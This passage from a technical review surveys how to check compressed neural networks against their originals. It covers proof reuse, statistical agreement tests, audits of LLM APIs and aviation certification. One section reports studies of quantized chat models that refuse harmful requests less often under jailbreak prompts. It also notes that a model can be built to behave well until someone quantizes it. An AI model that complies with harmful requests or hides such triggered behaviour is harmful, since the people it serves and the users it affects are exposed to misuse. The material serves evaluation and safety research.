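|---|---|---|
| Cores still valid | 95% to just under 100% in 76.8% of results; all of them in 17.4% | 80–100% in 47.2% of results; at most 20% in 16.7% |
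| Average speedup over the same solver without reuse | 14.1 times | 9.2 times |
| Previously undecided queries that reuse settled | 34.2% | 19.0% |

Fewer cores survived pruning, which can remove a connection that many contradictions depend on. On three of the pruning queries, MUC-G4 was much slower than the solver without reuse because the old cores misdirected the search. On ACAS Xu, the slowdowns were small and mostly occurred where the property was violated.

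Even for quantized networks, at least one core of the old proof failed in more than four fifths of the results, so the proof could rarely be reused in full. Rechecking is still faster because only a few parts of the tree are left to search.

The averages leave out queries on which both methods timed out. The baseline was also slow. Li and Li built their own solver around a standard linear programming tool so that other verifiers' search strategies wouldn't affect the comparison, and they concede that its overall performance may be unsatisfactory. PyRAT proved property 1 on each original ACAS Xu network in under three seconds, so proving a property from scratch with a current verifier may be faster than reusing a proof with MUC-G4. Li and Li suggest combining their method with a faster verifier, but the speedup would then have to be measured again.

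### Reusing the order of the splits

IVAN, an earlier tool, reuses the old search tree without storing any cores. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, illustrate it on a network with four ReLUs. Proving the property from scratch takes nine bound computations, one for each node of the tree. The proof attempt failed at four of those nodes, which were then split further. For a slightly altered network, IVAN can skip those four and compute bounds only at the five end nodes, where the old proof succeeded.

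IVAN can also remove splits that helped little. It scores a split by how much the lower bound rose in the half where the split helped less. In the example, the first split scores poorly. Removing it, along with one of the two subtrees below it, leaves three end nodes, and bounding these three proves the property. If a bound is too loose at some end node, IVAN splits further there, favoring neurons whose splits worked well before.

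On image classifiers with quantized weights, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as the same verifier starting from scratch, and on ACAS Xu it was 3.8 times as fast (both geometric means). The largest gain was on a query whose time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 because the tree shrank from 345 nodes to 28. Easy queries gained little or became slightly slower, but they took little time anyway.

The benefit depends on how much the weights change. Across five image classifiers, total time fell by a factor of 1.9 to 4.4 with 16-bit weights, but only 1.3 to 2.0 with 8-bit weights. When Ugare and colleagues also altered every weight at random, IVAN was faster on all five networks with changes of 2% but slower on four of them with changes of 10%.

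For changes confined to the last layer, there is a guarantee that the old tree will still work. Let m be the smallest margin by which the old proof succeeded at any end node, C the weights in the output condition, and η the greatest length of the vector entering the last layer. If the weight changes form a matrix E, they alter the checked quantity by at most ‖C‖ · ‖E‖ · η. No further splits are needed if

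‖E‖ ≤ m / (‖C‖ · η).

In the two-neuron example, m is 0.1, ‖C‖ is 1 and η is √5, so the limit is about 0.045. Moving the output weights from 1 and −1 to 1.03 and −0.97 is a change of 0.042, which is below the limit, so the old tree is certain to handle it. An old proof with a larger margin is therefore easier to reuse, although the method does not need a margin to be correct.

IVAN requires both networks to have the same architecture, so it works for quantization and for pruning that sets weights to zero, but not for a distilled network with a different architecture. MUC-G4 similarly requires every neuron in the compressed network to correspond to one in the original.

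### Stopping halfway through the network

Another way to reuse a proof is to save a result about the later layers. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) does this with templates. A template is a box of values at a middle layer from which the remaining layers provably produce the right class. When the verifier checks a new input region, it computes bounds only up to that layer, and the proof is finished if the bounds fit inside the box.

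In the paper's example, a neuron computes 5x₁ + 5x₂ for x₁ between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.4, so its value is between 1.5 and 2.5. Suppose the template box allows values from 1 to 3. If compression changes the weight on x₁ from 5 to 4, the range becomes 1.5 to 2.4, which still fits. Compression also changes the later layers, so the tool, FANC, first adjusts each box and checks that it is still valid for the compressed network. When a region doesn't fit in any box, FANC analyzes the remaining layers as usual.

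This saves time when many regions can share a few boxes. To prove that no change to a 2 × 2 patch of pixels alters the class of a digit, the verifier must check 729 regions, one for each position of the patch. On quantized networks, FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as the underlying verifier, with a median of 1.55. On pruned networks, it was up to 2.8 times as fast, with a median of 1.48. The figures for quantized networks exclude the time needed to create the templates. With that time included, along with the time to verify the original and one quantized copy, the speedup ranged from none to a factor of 2.35.

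The speedup from reusing the proof can disappear suddenly. On one digit classifier, it stayed near 2.8x until 60% of the weights had been removed, then fell to 1.09x at 70% and just below 1x at 80%.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, explain when templates fail to help. If the network has L equally slow layers, the template is at layer k, and a fraction ρ of the regions fit inside it, the share of work saved is

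ρ(L − k)/L.

If a network has seven layers and 90% of regions fall inside a template at layer 2, reusing the proof skips 64% of the layer-by-layer analysis. Creating the templates and comparing regions with them must take less time than this saves.

A wide template box captures more regions but is harder to prove safe. Any ReLU that is unstable in one captured region is also unstable in the template, so if different regions make different neurons unstable, the bounds for later layers become too loose. Das and colleagues measure the share of neurons that are stable across all the regions together, and find that templates are unlikely to save time when this share is low. Their tool, FastCert, samples a few queries to decide which layers should have templates, or whether to use none. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as earlier template reuse. They studied many queries about one network,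 but the same trade-off applies when the templates come from another network.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reuses contradictions from earlier queries without retesting them. This is sound only if the network is the same and the new query is narrower, such as a smaller radius around the same image. Any combination of ReLU states that was impossible for the wider query is then impossible for the narrower one. Reuse made verification 1.35 times as fast when searching for the largest safe radius and 1.92 times as fast when splitting difficult input regions. Compression changes the network, so contradictions from the reference network still need retesting. After that, a developer could use this method for further queries about the compressed network.

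### What the recheck guarantees

A successful recheck is as strong as a fresh proof of the same property, because the verifier tests every part of the argument on the compressed network's weights. A misleading old proof can waste time, but it cannot make a false property appear true. The user still has to trust the verifier, unless it produces a proof that an independent program can check.

MUC-G4 and IVAN are complete for ReLU networks, even when none of the old proof can be reused. FANC is as precise as the verifier it builds on, which is incomplete. If any of these tools stops without an answer, the property remains undecided for the compressed network, even if many of the old cores or templates still hold.

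The recheck covers only the properties it is run on. Reproving properties 1 and 2 for a quantized ACAS Xu network does not show that the network satisfies property 3, or that it usually gives the same advisory as the original. An ε-equivalence proof over an input region covers every property that the original satisfies there with enough margin, including properties written later. If the properties are few and all known, the recheck requires less and can succeed even when the networks differ too much for the transfer rule. If the list is likely to grow, an equivalence proof may be worth the extra effort.

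Ugare and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using IVAN to speed up differential verification when several altered versions of a network each need comparing with the original.

The developer must also have kept the old search tree, cores or templates, since verifiers usually discard them after each run. The proofs of MUC-G4 and FANC, like those of CEG4N, do not account for rounding between layers. MUC-G4's encoding changes only the weights and biases, and the quantized networks in the FANC tests convert their weights back to floating point before computing.

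### When pruning makes a fresh proof easier

Pruning can make the old proof unnecessary by making the network easier to verify from scratch. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, tested this with three verifiers and a ten-minute limit per query. The table shows how many robustness queries each one settled for a digit classifier with 112 hidden neurons:

| Network | Marabou (of 19) | MIPVerify (of 20) | ERAN (of 20) |
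|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of connections removed | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| About half the neurons removed | 5 | 15 | 17 |
| About three quarters of the neurons removed | 18 | 16 | 20 |

Removing a neuron also removes a ReLU that the verifier might have to split, while removing a connection saves some arithmetic but usually leaves the number of ReLUs unchanged. A faster version of ERAN that only computes bounds instead ran faster on the network with 90% of its connections removed than on the one with the fewest neurons. It took 0.23 and 0.40 seconds respectively, compared with 2.12 seconds on the unpruned network.

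Part of the improvement came before pruning, when Guidotti and colleagues trained the network with a penalty that pushes unimportant neurons toward zero. ERAN settled all 20 queries on this network before any of its 112 neurons were removed, apparently because the solver could ignore the inactive ones.

A query can be settled by finding a violation, so these counts do not show that the pruned networks are safer. Removing three quarters of the classifier's neurons lowered its accuracy from 98.2% to 95.1% and its robustness score under a standard attack from 0.322 to 0.170. Removing 90% of the connections instead left accuracy unchanged and raised the score slightly, to 0.346. On a second dataset, of clothing pictures, the network with fewer connections was the less robust of the two.

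Pruning can also increase the number of inputs around which a verifier can prove robustness. *Can pruning improve certified robustness of neural networks?* (2022) attributes this partly to pruned networks having fewer unstable neurons, which tightens the verifier's bounds. It also proposes a pruning method that favors stable neurons. Some of the extra proofs may therefore succeed because the network is easier to verify, not because it is more robust.

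A pruned network can help find faults in its original. In *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper on using pruned networks as stand-ins, searching the pruned network first usually found an adversarial input for the original faster. With the heaviest pruning, the search was much faster but found fewer such inputs. Any input found this way has to be run on the original, because the pruned network may fail where the original does not.

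## Statistical comparison when proof is out of reach

When a verifier times out, or a network is too large for anyone to attempt a proof, a developer can still try to show that the two networks agree on most inputs. For a tolerance ε, a share γ and a random input x from a stated distribution, the claim is

P(‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε) ≥ γ.

With γ = 0.999, the outputs may differ by more than ε on one input in a thousand, and by any amount on those inputs. For classifiers, the condition inside the brackets becomes "both networks choose the same class".

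This claim allows some disagreements, so one counterexample does not refute it. The transfer rule weakens in the same way. If the reference satisfies a property with a margin of at least ε, the compressed network violates it on at most a fraction 1 − γ of inputs. ACAS Xu makes one decision per second, so a fraction of 0.001 would mean one violation every 17 minutes on average.

The claim also depends on the distribution. In the two-class example from the jet classifiers, the two networks disagree only for x between 0 and 0.02. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, they agree on 99% of inputs. If x in actual use is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, they agree on only 90%. A proof that covers every input in a region also covers every smaller region inside it, but the share of inputs on which the networks agree can change in a smaller region.

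### What a sample can support

The simplest way to estimate the share is to run both networks on random inputs and count the disagreements. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance that n independent inputs show none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If two networks disagree at a rate of p = 0.001, the probability of seeing no disagreement in n = 3,000 independent inputs is just under 0.05. So if 3,000 inputs produce no disagreement, the upper limit on the rate is about 0.1% at 95% confidence. A single disagreement among the 3,000 raises that limit to about 0.16%. For other sample sizes with no disagreements, the limit is roughly 3/n.

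The 99.9% is the share of inputs on which the networks agree, and the 95% is the confidence level of the test. If the networks disagreed on more than 0.1% of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreements in 3,000 sampled inputs would be less than 5%. The same inputs also support a disagreement rate of at most 0.15% at 99% confidence.

The calculation assumes that inputs are drawn independently from the stated distribution. 3,000 consecutive frames from one car journey don't meet this assumption, and benchmark questions often don't either. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, treat benchmark questions as independent draws from one distribution, but acknowledge that people may have picked them by hand. The developer must also keep the test inputs separate from any inputs used to choose the compressed network, such as the stored list in CEG4N.

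Sampling works for networks of any size, because it only requires running them. But ruling out rare disagreements takes many samples. Limiting the disagreement rate to one in a million takes three million sampled inputs on which the networks all agree. Random simulation of ACAS Xu, for example, rarely produced the kind of collision that Bak and Tran's backward search found.

### Bounding the share without sampling

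*SimCert* calculates a guaranteed share from the networks' weights. Like the differential verifiers for pruned networks, it follows the difference δ(x) = f(x) − g(x) through the layers, and it ends with two linear functions of the input that enclose it:

δᴸ(x) ≤ δ(x) ≤ δᵁ(x).

The difference can leave the range from −ε to ε at the top or at the bottom. Adding the two probabilities of failure gives

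P(|δ(x)| ≤ ε) ≥ P(δᵁ(x) ≤ ε) + P(δᴸ(x) ≥ −ε) − 1.

The mean and variance of a linear function are easy to compute, and standard inequalities turn them into bounds on these probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the mean and the range R. It limits the chance that a quantity lands at least t beyond its mean, on one side, to

exp(−2t²/R²).

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance σ² and the largest possible deviation from the mean, M:

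exp(−t²/(2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

In the paper's example, x is uniform between −1 and 1, the lower line is 0.09x − 0.45, the upper line is 0.03x + 0.40, and ε is 0.5. The lower line has mean −0.45, which is t = 0.05 above −ε. Its range is 0.18, its variance is 0.0027 and its largest deviation from the mean is 0.09. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the lower line falls below −0.5 at 0.857, and Bernstein's bounds it at 0.743.

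| Method | Upper line at most 0.5 | Lower line at least −0.5 | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.996 | 0.143 | 0.139 |
| Bernstein | 0.979 | 0.257 | 0.236 |
| Direct calculation | 1 | 0.778 | 0.778 |

The last row can be calculated without an inequality. The upper line never exceeds 0.43, and the lower line stays above −0.5 when x > −0.556, which covers 77.8% of the interval. Both inequalities give much weaker bounds because they must also hold for many other distributions, including ones that put far more weight near the ends of the range. Bernstein's gives a better bound for the lower line but a slightly worse one for the upper line.

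The paper calls the step from 0.139 to 0.236 an 11.3% improvement. This matches the relative fall in the maximum possible share of failures, from 0.861 to 0.764, while the guaranteed share rises by 70%. Either way, most of the loss comes from the inequalities. The direct calculation takes more work with many independent uniform inputs, but a computer can closely approximate the distribution of a weighted sum, so there is probably room for improvement.

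This guarantee follows mathematically from the assumed distribution, so it doesn't have the second percentage that a sampling result has. *SimCert* calls γ a "confidence level", which can confuse readers. A result at "99.99% confidence" means that the networks may disagree on up to one input in 10,000.

The experiments mostly measure the certified radius, which is how far the inputs may vary around a given point while the guarantee still holds. For an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons, 30 randomly chosen pixels could vary:

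| Pruned | ε | Radius for all inputs (NeuroDiff) | 99.99% of inputs, Hoeffding | 99.99% of inputs, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Allowing the guarantee to fail for one input in 10,000 makes the radius 9% to 20% larger than a proof for all inputs allows. This gain is modest, and many developers would do better to keep the stronger guarantee. On two digit classifiers, Bernstein's inequality gave radii 53% and 44% larger than Hoeffding's for the same share of inputs, but the paper reports no worst-case radii for these classifiers. On all 45 ACAS Xu networks, Bernstein's inequality also narrowed the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the share more than Hoeffding's did, especially at small tolerances.

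*SimCert* assumes that the inputs vary independently. Suppose 100 pixels have equal weight in one of the linear bounds. The standard deviation of their sum is ten times that of a single pixel if they vary independently, but 100 times if they all brighten together when the lighting changes. In the second case, the real share of agreement can be well below the certified one. The certificate is valid for random pixel noise, but using it for real variation in images or flight data would need justification.

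### Do two language models produce the same text?

*SimCert* handles feed-forward networks and leaves transformers, the design behind language models, to future work. No safety or equivalence proof is available for full-scale language models. According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), existing guarantees at that scale cover things such as a filter around the model, a distribution of prompts or a record of actions, but not the network's own worst-case behavior. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports solver-checked results at the scale of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. These results cover one behavior, closing quotation marks, on a declared set of prompts, and apply to a specially constructed version of the model.

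A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing each token at random from a computed distribution. Two models therefore agree fully if they give every possible text the same probability. Even a statistical test of this needs a very large sample to catch every kind of difference. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a test that compares a model's output with a written reference distribution, with a tolerance ε for the distance between them and a probability δ that the test errs. The required sample grows almost in proportion to the number of possible texts. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 16 billion texts of just two tokens.

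Practical tests look for particular kinds of difference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, wanted to know whether companies that serve a model over the internet run the published weights or a cheaper version. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service, Q, and to a trusted copy, P. Let s(P, Q) be the average number of positions at which a text from P and a text from Q, written for the same prompt, have the same token. The test statistic is

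s(P, P) + s(Q, Q) − 2s(P, Q).

The statistic is close to zero if texts from the two sources match each other as often as texts from the same source do. To find out how large it can get by chance, the auditor computes it repeatedly for pairs of samples that both come from the trusted copy.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten texts per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration in about three quarters of trials. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services. A flag shows that the text differs from the reference, but the cause could be quantization, a different setting or a software error.

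The statistic cannot detect every difference. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. They never give the same answer, but in both models "yes" and "no" are equally likely at each position, so the expected statistic is zero.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that takes only one response per prompt from the service and compares it with 100 from the trusted copy. The test ranks the responses by how highly the trusted copy rates their tokens. If the models are the same, the service's response is equally likely to have any rank. This test usually detected 4-bit copies better than the earlier test, but neither reliably detected 8-bit copies of two of the three models.

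Honest services choose their own settings for randomness, repetition and default instructions, which also change the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated both earlier tests to tolerate such settings. In its main comparison, neither test could then detect a service that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. Its own method first adjusts for differences that affect the whole batch, then counts the individual responses that remain very improbable under the claimed model. It detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. However, the substitutes were different models, and the evaluation counted services with 8-bit weights as honest, so passing this audit does not show that a service runs the model at full precision.

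Some services also report the probability of each token, which makes small changes much easier to see. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detected a single step of further training from one-token answers, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

### Testing for a tolerable difference

These tests suit an auditor who wants to catch an undisclosed change. They are less useful to a developer who has quantized a model and already knows it differs from the original, because a sensitive enough test will reject equality even if the difference is harmless. Failing to detect a difference is not evidence of equivalence either, since a weak test may miss a serious one.

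The developer needs a tolerance, just as in an ε-equivalence proof. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, proposes choosing a margin m for the difference in accuracy before the test, then showing that the true difference lies between −m and m. Both models answer the same questions. If d is the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right, Singh puts the number of questions needed at about

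n = 6.18 · d/m².

The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is then at most 5%. When the true accuracies are equal, the chance of correctly declaring equivalence is about 60%, not the 80% given in the paper, because the estimate has to be far enough from both −m and m. Reaching 80% requires a factor of about 8.56 instead of 6.18. For d = 0.12 and a margin of two percentage points, that raises n from about 1,855 to about 2,570. Halving the margin to one point quadruples n.

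Singh compared two common 4-bit quantization methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The resulting models differed in accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points, but on 17.7% of the problems one model was right and the other wrong. Showing that their accuracies were equivalent to within two percentage points would have taken at least 2,730 problems. In public test records, Singh found 145 cases where a compressed model matched its baseline's accuracy exactly, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. Singh also audited 16 published equivalence claims and found that none had a margin set in advance.

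The claim that two networks' accuracies differ by at most a set margin is much weaker than the claim that they agree on a share γ of inputs. Inputs that only one network gets right offset inputs that only the other gets right, and two wrong answers count as equal even if one is far more harmful than the other.

In a related test for evidence that compression made a model worse, Kübler and colleagues count only the questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. A question is a loss if only the original model gets it right, and a gain if only the compressed model does. If compression did no overall harm, losses and gains should be equally likely, and the chance of seeing at least 60 losses in 100 such questions would be only 2.8%. They recommend leaving out questions on which the models are unlikely to differ, which saves time without weakening the test. But the remaining questions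 no longer represent the original distribution, so the rate of change among them cannot be used to estimate 1 − γ.

### Refusal before and after quantization

A quantized chat model can keep good general scores yet refuse fewer harmful requests than the original, although developers often assume otherwise. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 quantized versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, a standard measure of text quality improved or fell by less than two percentage points, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of these nine used the quantization methods AWQ or GPTQ. Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, changed the refusal rate, as judged by another AI model, by at most 2.7 points on any of the six models.

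Other studies disagree about the direction of the effect. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes the findings on quantization after training as inconclusive, with some evidence that moderate quantization makes a model harder to misuse. It also notes that most of the tests were in English.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, helps to explain the disagreement. The study compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies in two settings. In one, the evaluation supplied the first few words of a compliant reply to a harmful request. In the other, the model received jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around refusals, and began the reply itself. The table shows the change in the share of replies that complied, in percentage points:

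| Setting | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Reply already begun | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |

Only +6.2 and −10.3 were statistically significant. The size of the Qwen2.5 effect is uncertain because an AI judge produced the figure in the table, while Kaya's own labels gave +19.4, with an interval from 6 to 33. The 4-bit Llama model also refused more of the harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, by 5.7 points, so it is not simply safer.

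Kaya used 8-bit copies to see how much the results vary when quantization has little effect. When these copies were given the start of a reply, the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out and no overall rate changed significantly. A changed answer to one prompt disproves exact agreement, but it is not evidence that the model refuses less often.

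The next experiment changed the original weights by as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in random patterns. Refusal shifted in both directions, and the shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors moved the estimates the opposite way, and doubling the errors made the shifts larger. The direction of the shift therefore depended on the particular errors, much as the two-neuron network became unsafe at four fractional bits because its weight happened to round up.

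This makes it hard to predict safety from the size of the change. With half the real rounding error, the Llama model assigned almost the same probabilities as the original to a set of harmless reference replies, yet its compliance rate on jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. Kaya concludes that developers should directly compare each quantized version with its original. The evidence comes from three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the shifts may differ in size in larger models.

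A model can also be built to behave well until someone quantizes it. Average agreement can miss this because the bad behavior may appear only on prompts that are rare or absent in the test distribution. Finding no disagreement on 3,000 ordinary prompts limits the disagreement rate only for ordinary prompts, and someone who wants to misuse the model chooses prompts deliberately. It helps to test safety-related prompts separately. If 400 independent prompts of one kind produce no change in refusal, the rate of change for that kind is at most about 0.75% at 95% confidence, but this limit may not apply to prompts that someone designs later.

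## Aviation certification: what must be shown for a converted model

A manufacturer that wants to put a neural network on an aircraft has to convince a regulator that the network still works properly after it is converted for the onboard computer. In Europe the regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, distinguishes the trained model, which exists at the end of training, from the inference model, which runs on the aircraft.

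A trained model goes through three steps before deployment. Conversion freezes the weights, removes parts used only in training and often changes the file format. Optimization adapts the model to the processor. Engineers then build the optimized model into software or hardware.

The concept paper is not binding, but companies can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists two newer documents, a November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI and a June 2026 proposal for Issue 03 of the concept paper. Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations without a human present, and EASA took comments on it until August 12. The objectives below come from Issue 02.

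### Preserving properties, comparing outputs

Under the central objective, IMP-06, the company seeking approval must verify that any conversion, optimization or implementation step "has not adversely altered the defined model properties". It must first list the properties that these steps should preserve. EASA expects this objective to need specific verification methods, such as formal methods.

Besides checking properties, the company must compare the inference model's outputs with the trained model's. Under Objective IMP-01, it must state the tolerances it expects between them, so the outputs don't have to match exactly. The word "adversely" in IMP-06 also allows improvements, so an inference model that corrects one of the trained model's mistakes could satisfy that objective.

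If pruning or quantization changes the model's behavior, the company documents the change and assesses its effect as part of training and validation, under objective LM-06. During implementation, the company may only make optimizations that leave behavior and performance unaffected within the stated tolerances. The distinction is unclear because EASA names quantization as an example under LM-06 but lists the choice of a fixed-point format among the optimizations allowed during implementation. Presumably, the treatment depends on whether the change stays within the tolerances.

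A network that is pruned and then converted for a chip may therefore need two comparisons, one between the original and the pruned network and one between the pruned network and the chip's version. The two tolerances add up.

Further objectives call for testing the inference model on the test data, with sensor noise, in adverse conditions such as fog, and on the target platform. If an approved model later moves to a different processor, EASA expects the evidence about training to stay the same, but the implementation objectives apply again.

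### The joint industry standard is still a draft

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Its publication date has slipped repeatedly. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) expected a first public version in the second quarter of 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026.

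According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), the standard's main objective for implementation is "semantics preservation" of the trained model on the final hardware. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under the draft, the developer writes a model description that defines every operation and how the operations connect. The implementation must preserve the meaning of that description. The objectives do not prescribe a method, and Valot and colleagues read them as allowing both exact and approximate reproduction.

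Exact reproduction means the two models' outputs match bit for bit. This is hard because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. A compiler may also combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds only once, or keep an intermediate result in a more precise register. The developer would have to copy these details from the training software, which changes regularly.

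Approximate reproduction allows the outputs to differ as long as the properties verified on the trained model still hold. Both the draft standard and EASA's guidance so far cover only functions whose failure would have minor or major consequences, the two least severe classes, and exclude functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

### Setting aside part of the margin for conversion

Valot and colleagues, who work at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, propose a rule for the approximate case. Let M(f) be the trained model's error against the true values in the test data, M(g) the same error for the converted model, and R the highest acceptable error. The developer chooses a tolerance ε and calculates a budget b such that

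M(f) ≤ R − b and |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε on every test input ⇒ M(g) ≤ R.

This is the transfer rule again, with a requirement on average performance instead of one on each output. For the mean absolute error, b equals ε because no single error can grow by more than ε.

They applied the rule to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its mean absolute error is 0.053 and the limit is 0.07, which leaves 0.017 for conversion. The strictest requirement concerns R², the share of the variation in the true values that the model explains. It must be at least 0.83 and the trained model reaches 0.841, for which Valot and colleagues calculate a tolerance of 0.008. They then compared the converted versions with the trained model on 4,288 test samples:

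| Version | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, embedded processor | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit integers, server | 0.0004 | yes |
| 14-bit integers, server | 0.002 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16), server | 0.003 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16), server | 0.02 | no |
| 12-bit integers, server | 0.02 | no |
| 10-bit integers, server | 0.03 | no |

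The tolerance of 0.008 is too large for a worst-case guarantee. Its formula uses the trained model's average signed error, in which positive and negative errors cancel. Suppose the model is off by +0.1 on one input and −0.1 on another. The signed average is zero, and the mean squared error is 0.01. If conversion moves both outputs 0.01 further from the truth, the mean squared error rises to 0.0121, but the formula gives only 0.0101. The formula is valid if the conversion errors are unrelated to the model's own errors. Without that assumption, the mean absolute error must replace the signed average, and the tolerance falls to about 0.003. Both integer formats that passed still pass, while FP16 is at the limit. For a second network, which estimates loads on the aircraft, the same correction lowers the tolerance from 0.015 to about 0.003, and every version that Valot and colleagues accepted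 still passes.

The table shows the largest differences observed on test samples, and other inputs could produce larger ones. Valot and colleagues leave a sound proof of the tolerance to future work and doubt that the test set is enough to verify an implementation. An ε-equivalence proof could supply that proof. The loads network is a plain three-layer ReLU network, which suits the equivalence verifiers described earlier. The weight estimator is recurrent, meaning it carries information from one time step to the next, but those verifiers are built for feed-forward networks.

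### Which evidence covers what

| Evidence | Duty it supports | Region | Arithmetic | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property proof on the deployed network | IMP-06, for that property | every input that satisfies P | the arithmetic in the verifier's encoding | covered only if the device computes exactly what the encoding describes |
| Equivalence bound plus the trained model's margin | the output tolerance, and IMP-06 for each property with enough margin | every input covered by both proofs | the arithmetic in the encodings of both networks | same condition as above |
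| Tests on the target device | measured performance, stability and robustness | only the tested inputs | the arithmetic the device really uses | that device, with that compiler and those settings |

A developer can supplement a proof with tests that check whether the device's outputs match those of the verifier's encoding bit for bit on many inputs. An exact match is easier to achieve with integer networks, because a sum of integers is the same in any order unless an intermediate result overflows or is clamped. The developer could therefore prove that the integer network's outputs stay close to the floating-point network's, and then require the chip to reproduce the integer network's outputs exactly.

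A proof is often limited by the input region it covers. In its discussion of robustness, EASA notes that formal methods currently appear to be limited to local evaluations. Covering a large region usually means dividing it into many pieces, and the verifier may time out on some of them.

### Keeping the table where agreement is unproved

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, found a way to deal with unresolved pieces. They wanted to replace the lookup table of the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, which takes up 4 GB, with neural networks. They considered the ten properties from the Reluplex paper insufficient for certification. Aviation authorities already recognize the table as the standard for the system's behavior, so Damour and colleagues set out to prove that the networks agree with it:

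1. Divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighboring entries in the table.
2. For each box, list the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. Try to prove that the network gives no other advisory anywhere in the box.
4. If the proof fails, add the box to a list and keep the corresponding part of the table on board.

In flight, a small program finds the box that contains the aircraft's current state. If that box is on the list, the system uses the table; otherwise, it uses the network.

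In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so the network must give that advisory everywhere in the box. In the others, any of the corner advisories is acceptable. The boundary between two advisories may therefore shift, but only within boxes where the corner advisories differ. This avoids the problem with the jet classifiers, where even a slight boundary shift disproved Top-1 equivalence.

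Each check concerns an ordinary property of one network, so any suitable verifier can perform it. The table supplies the output condition for every box, so nobody has to write thousands of specifications by hand.

With no vertical separation between the aircraft, there are about 36.8 million boxes. Damour and colleagues fixed the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, which reduced the number to 304,000. They first ran DeepPoly, which only computes bounds. This took about 15 minutes. They then ran two complete verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, on the boxes DeepPoly had not resolved.

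The earlier ACAS Xu networks were compared with two new sets trained on the entire table. Overfitting was desirable because the networks only had to reproduce the table.

| Networks | Time for the complete verifiers | Size of the list | Boxes on the list | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier networks | 63 hours | 974 kB | about 40,600 | 87% |
| New, six hidden layers of 50 neurons | 48 hours | 4.1 kB | about 170 | 99.94% |
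| New, hidden layers of 128, 64, 32 and 16 neurons | 56 hours | 4.0 kB | about 170 | 99.94% |

The last two columns follow from the size of the list, since each box takes up 24 bytes.

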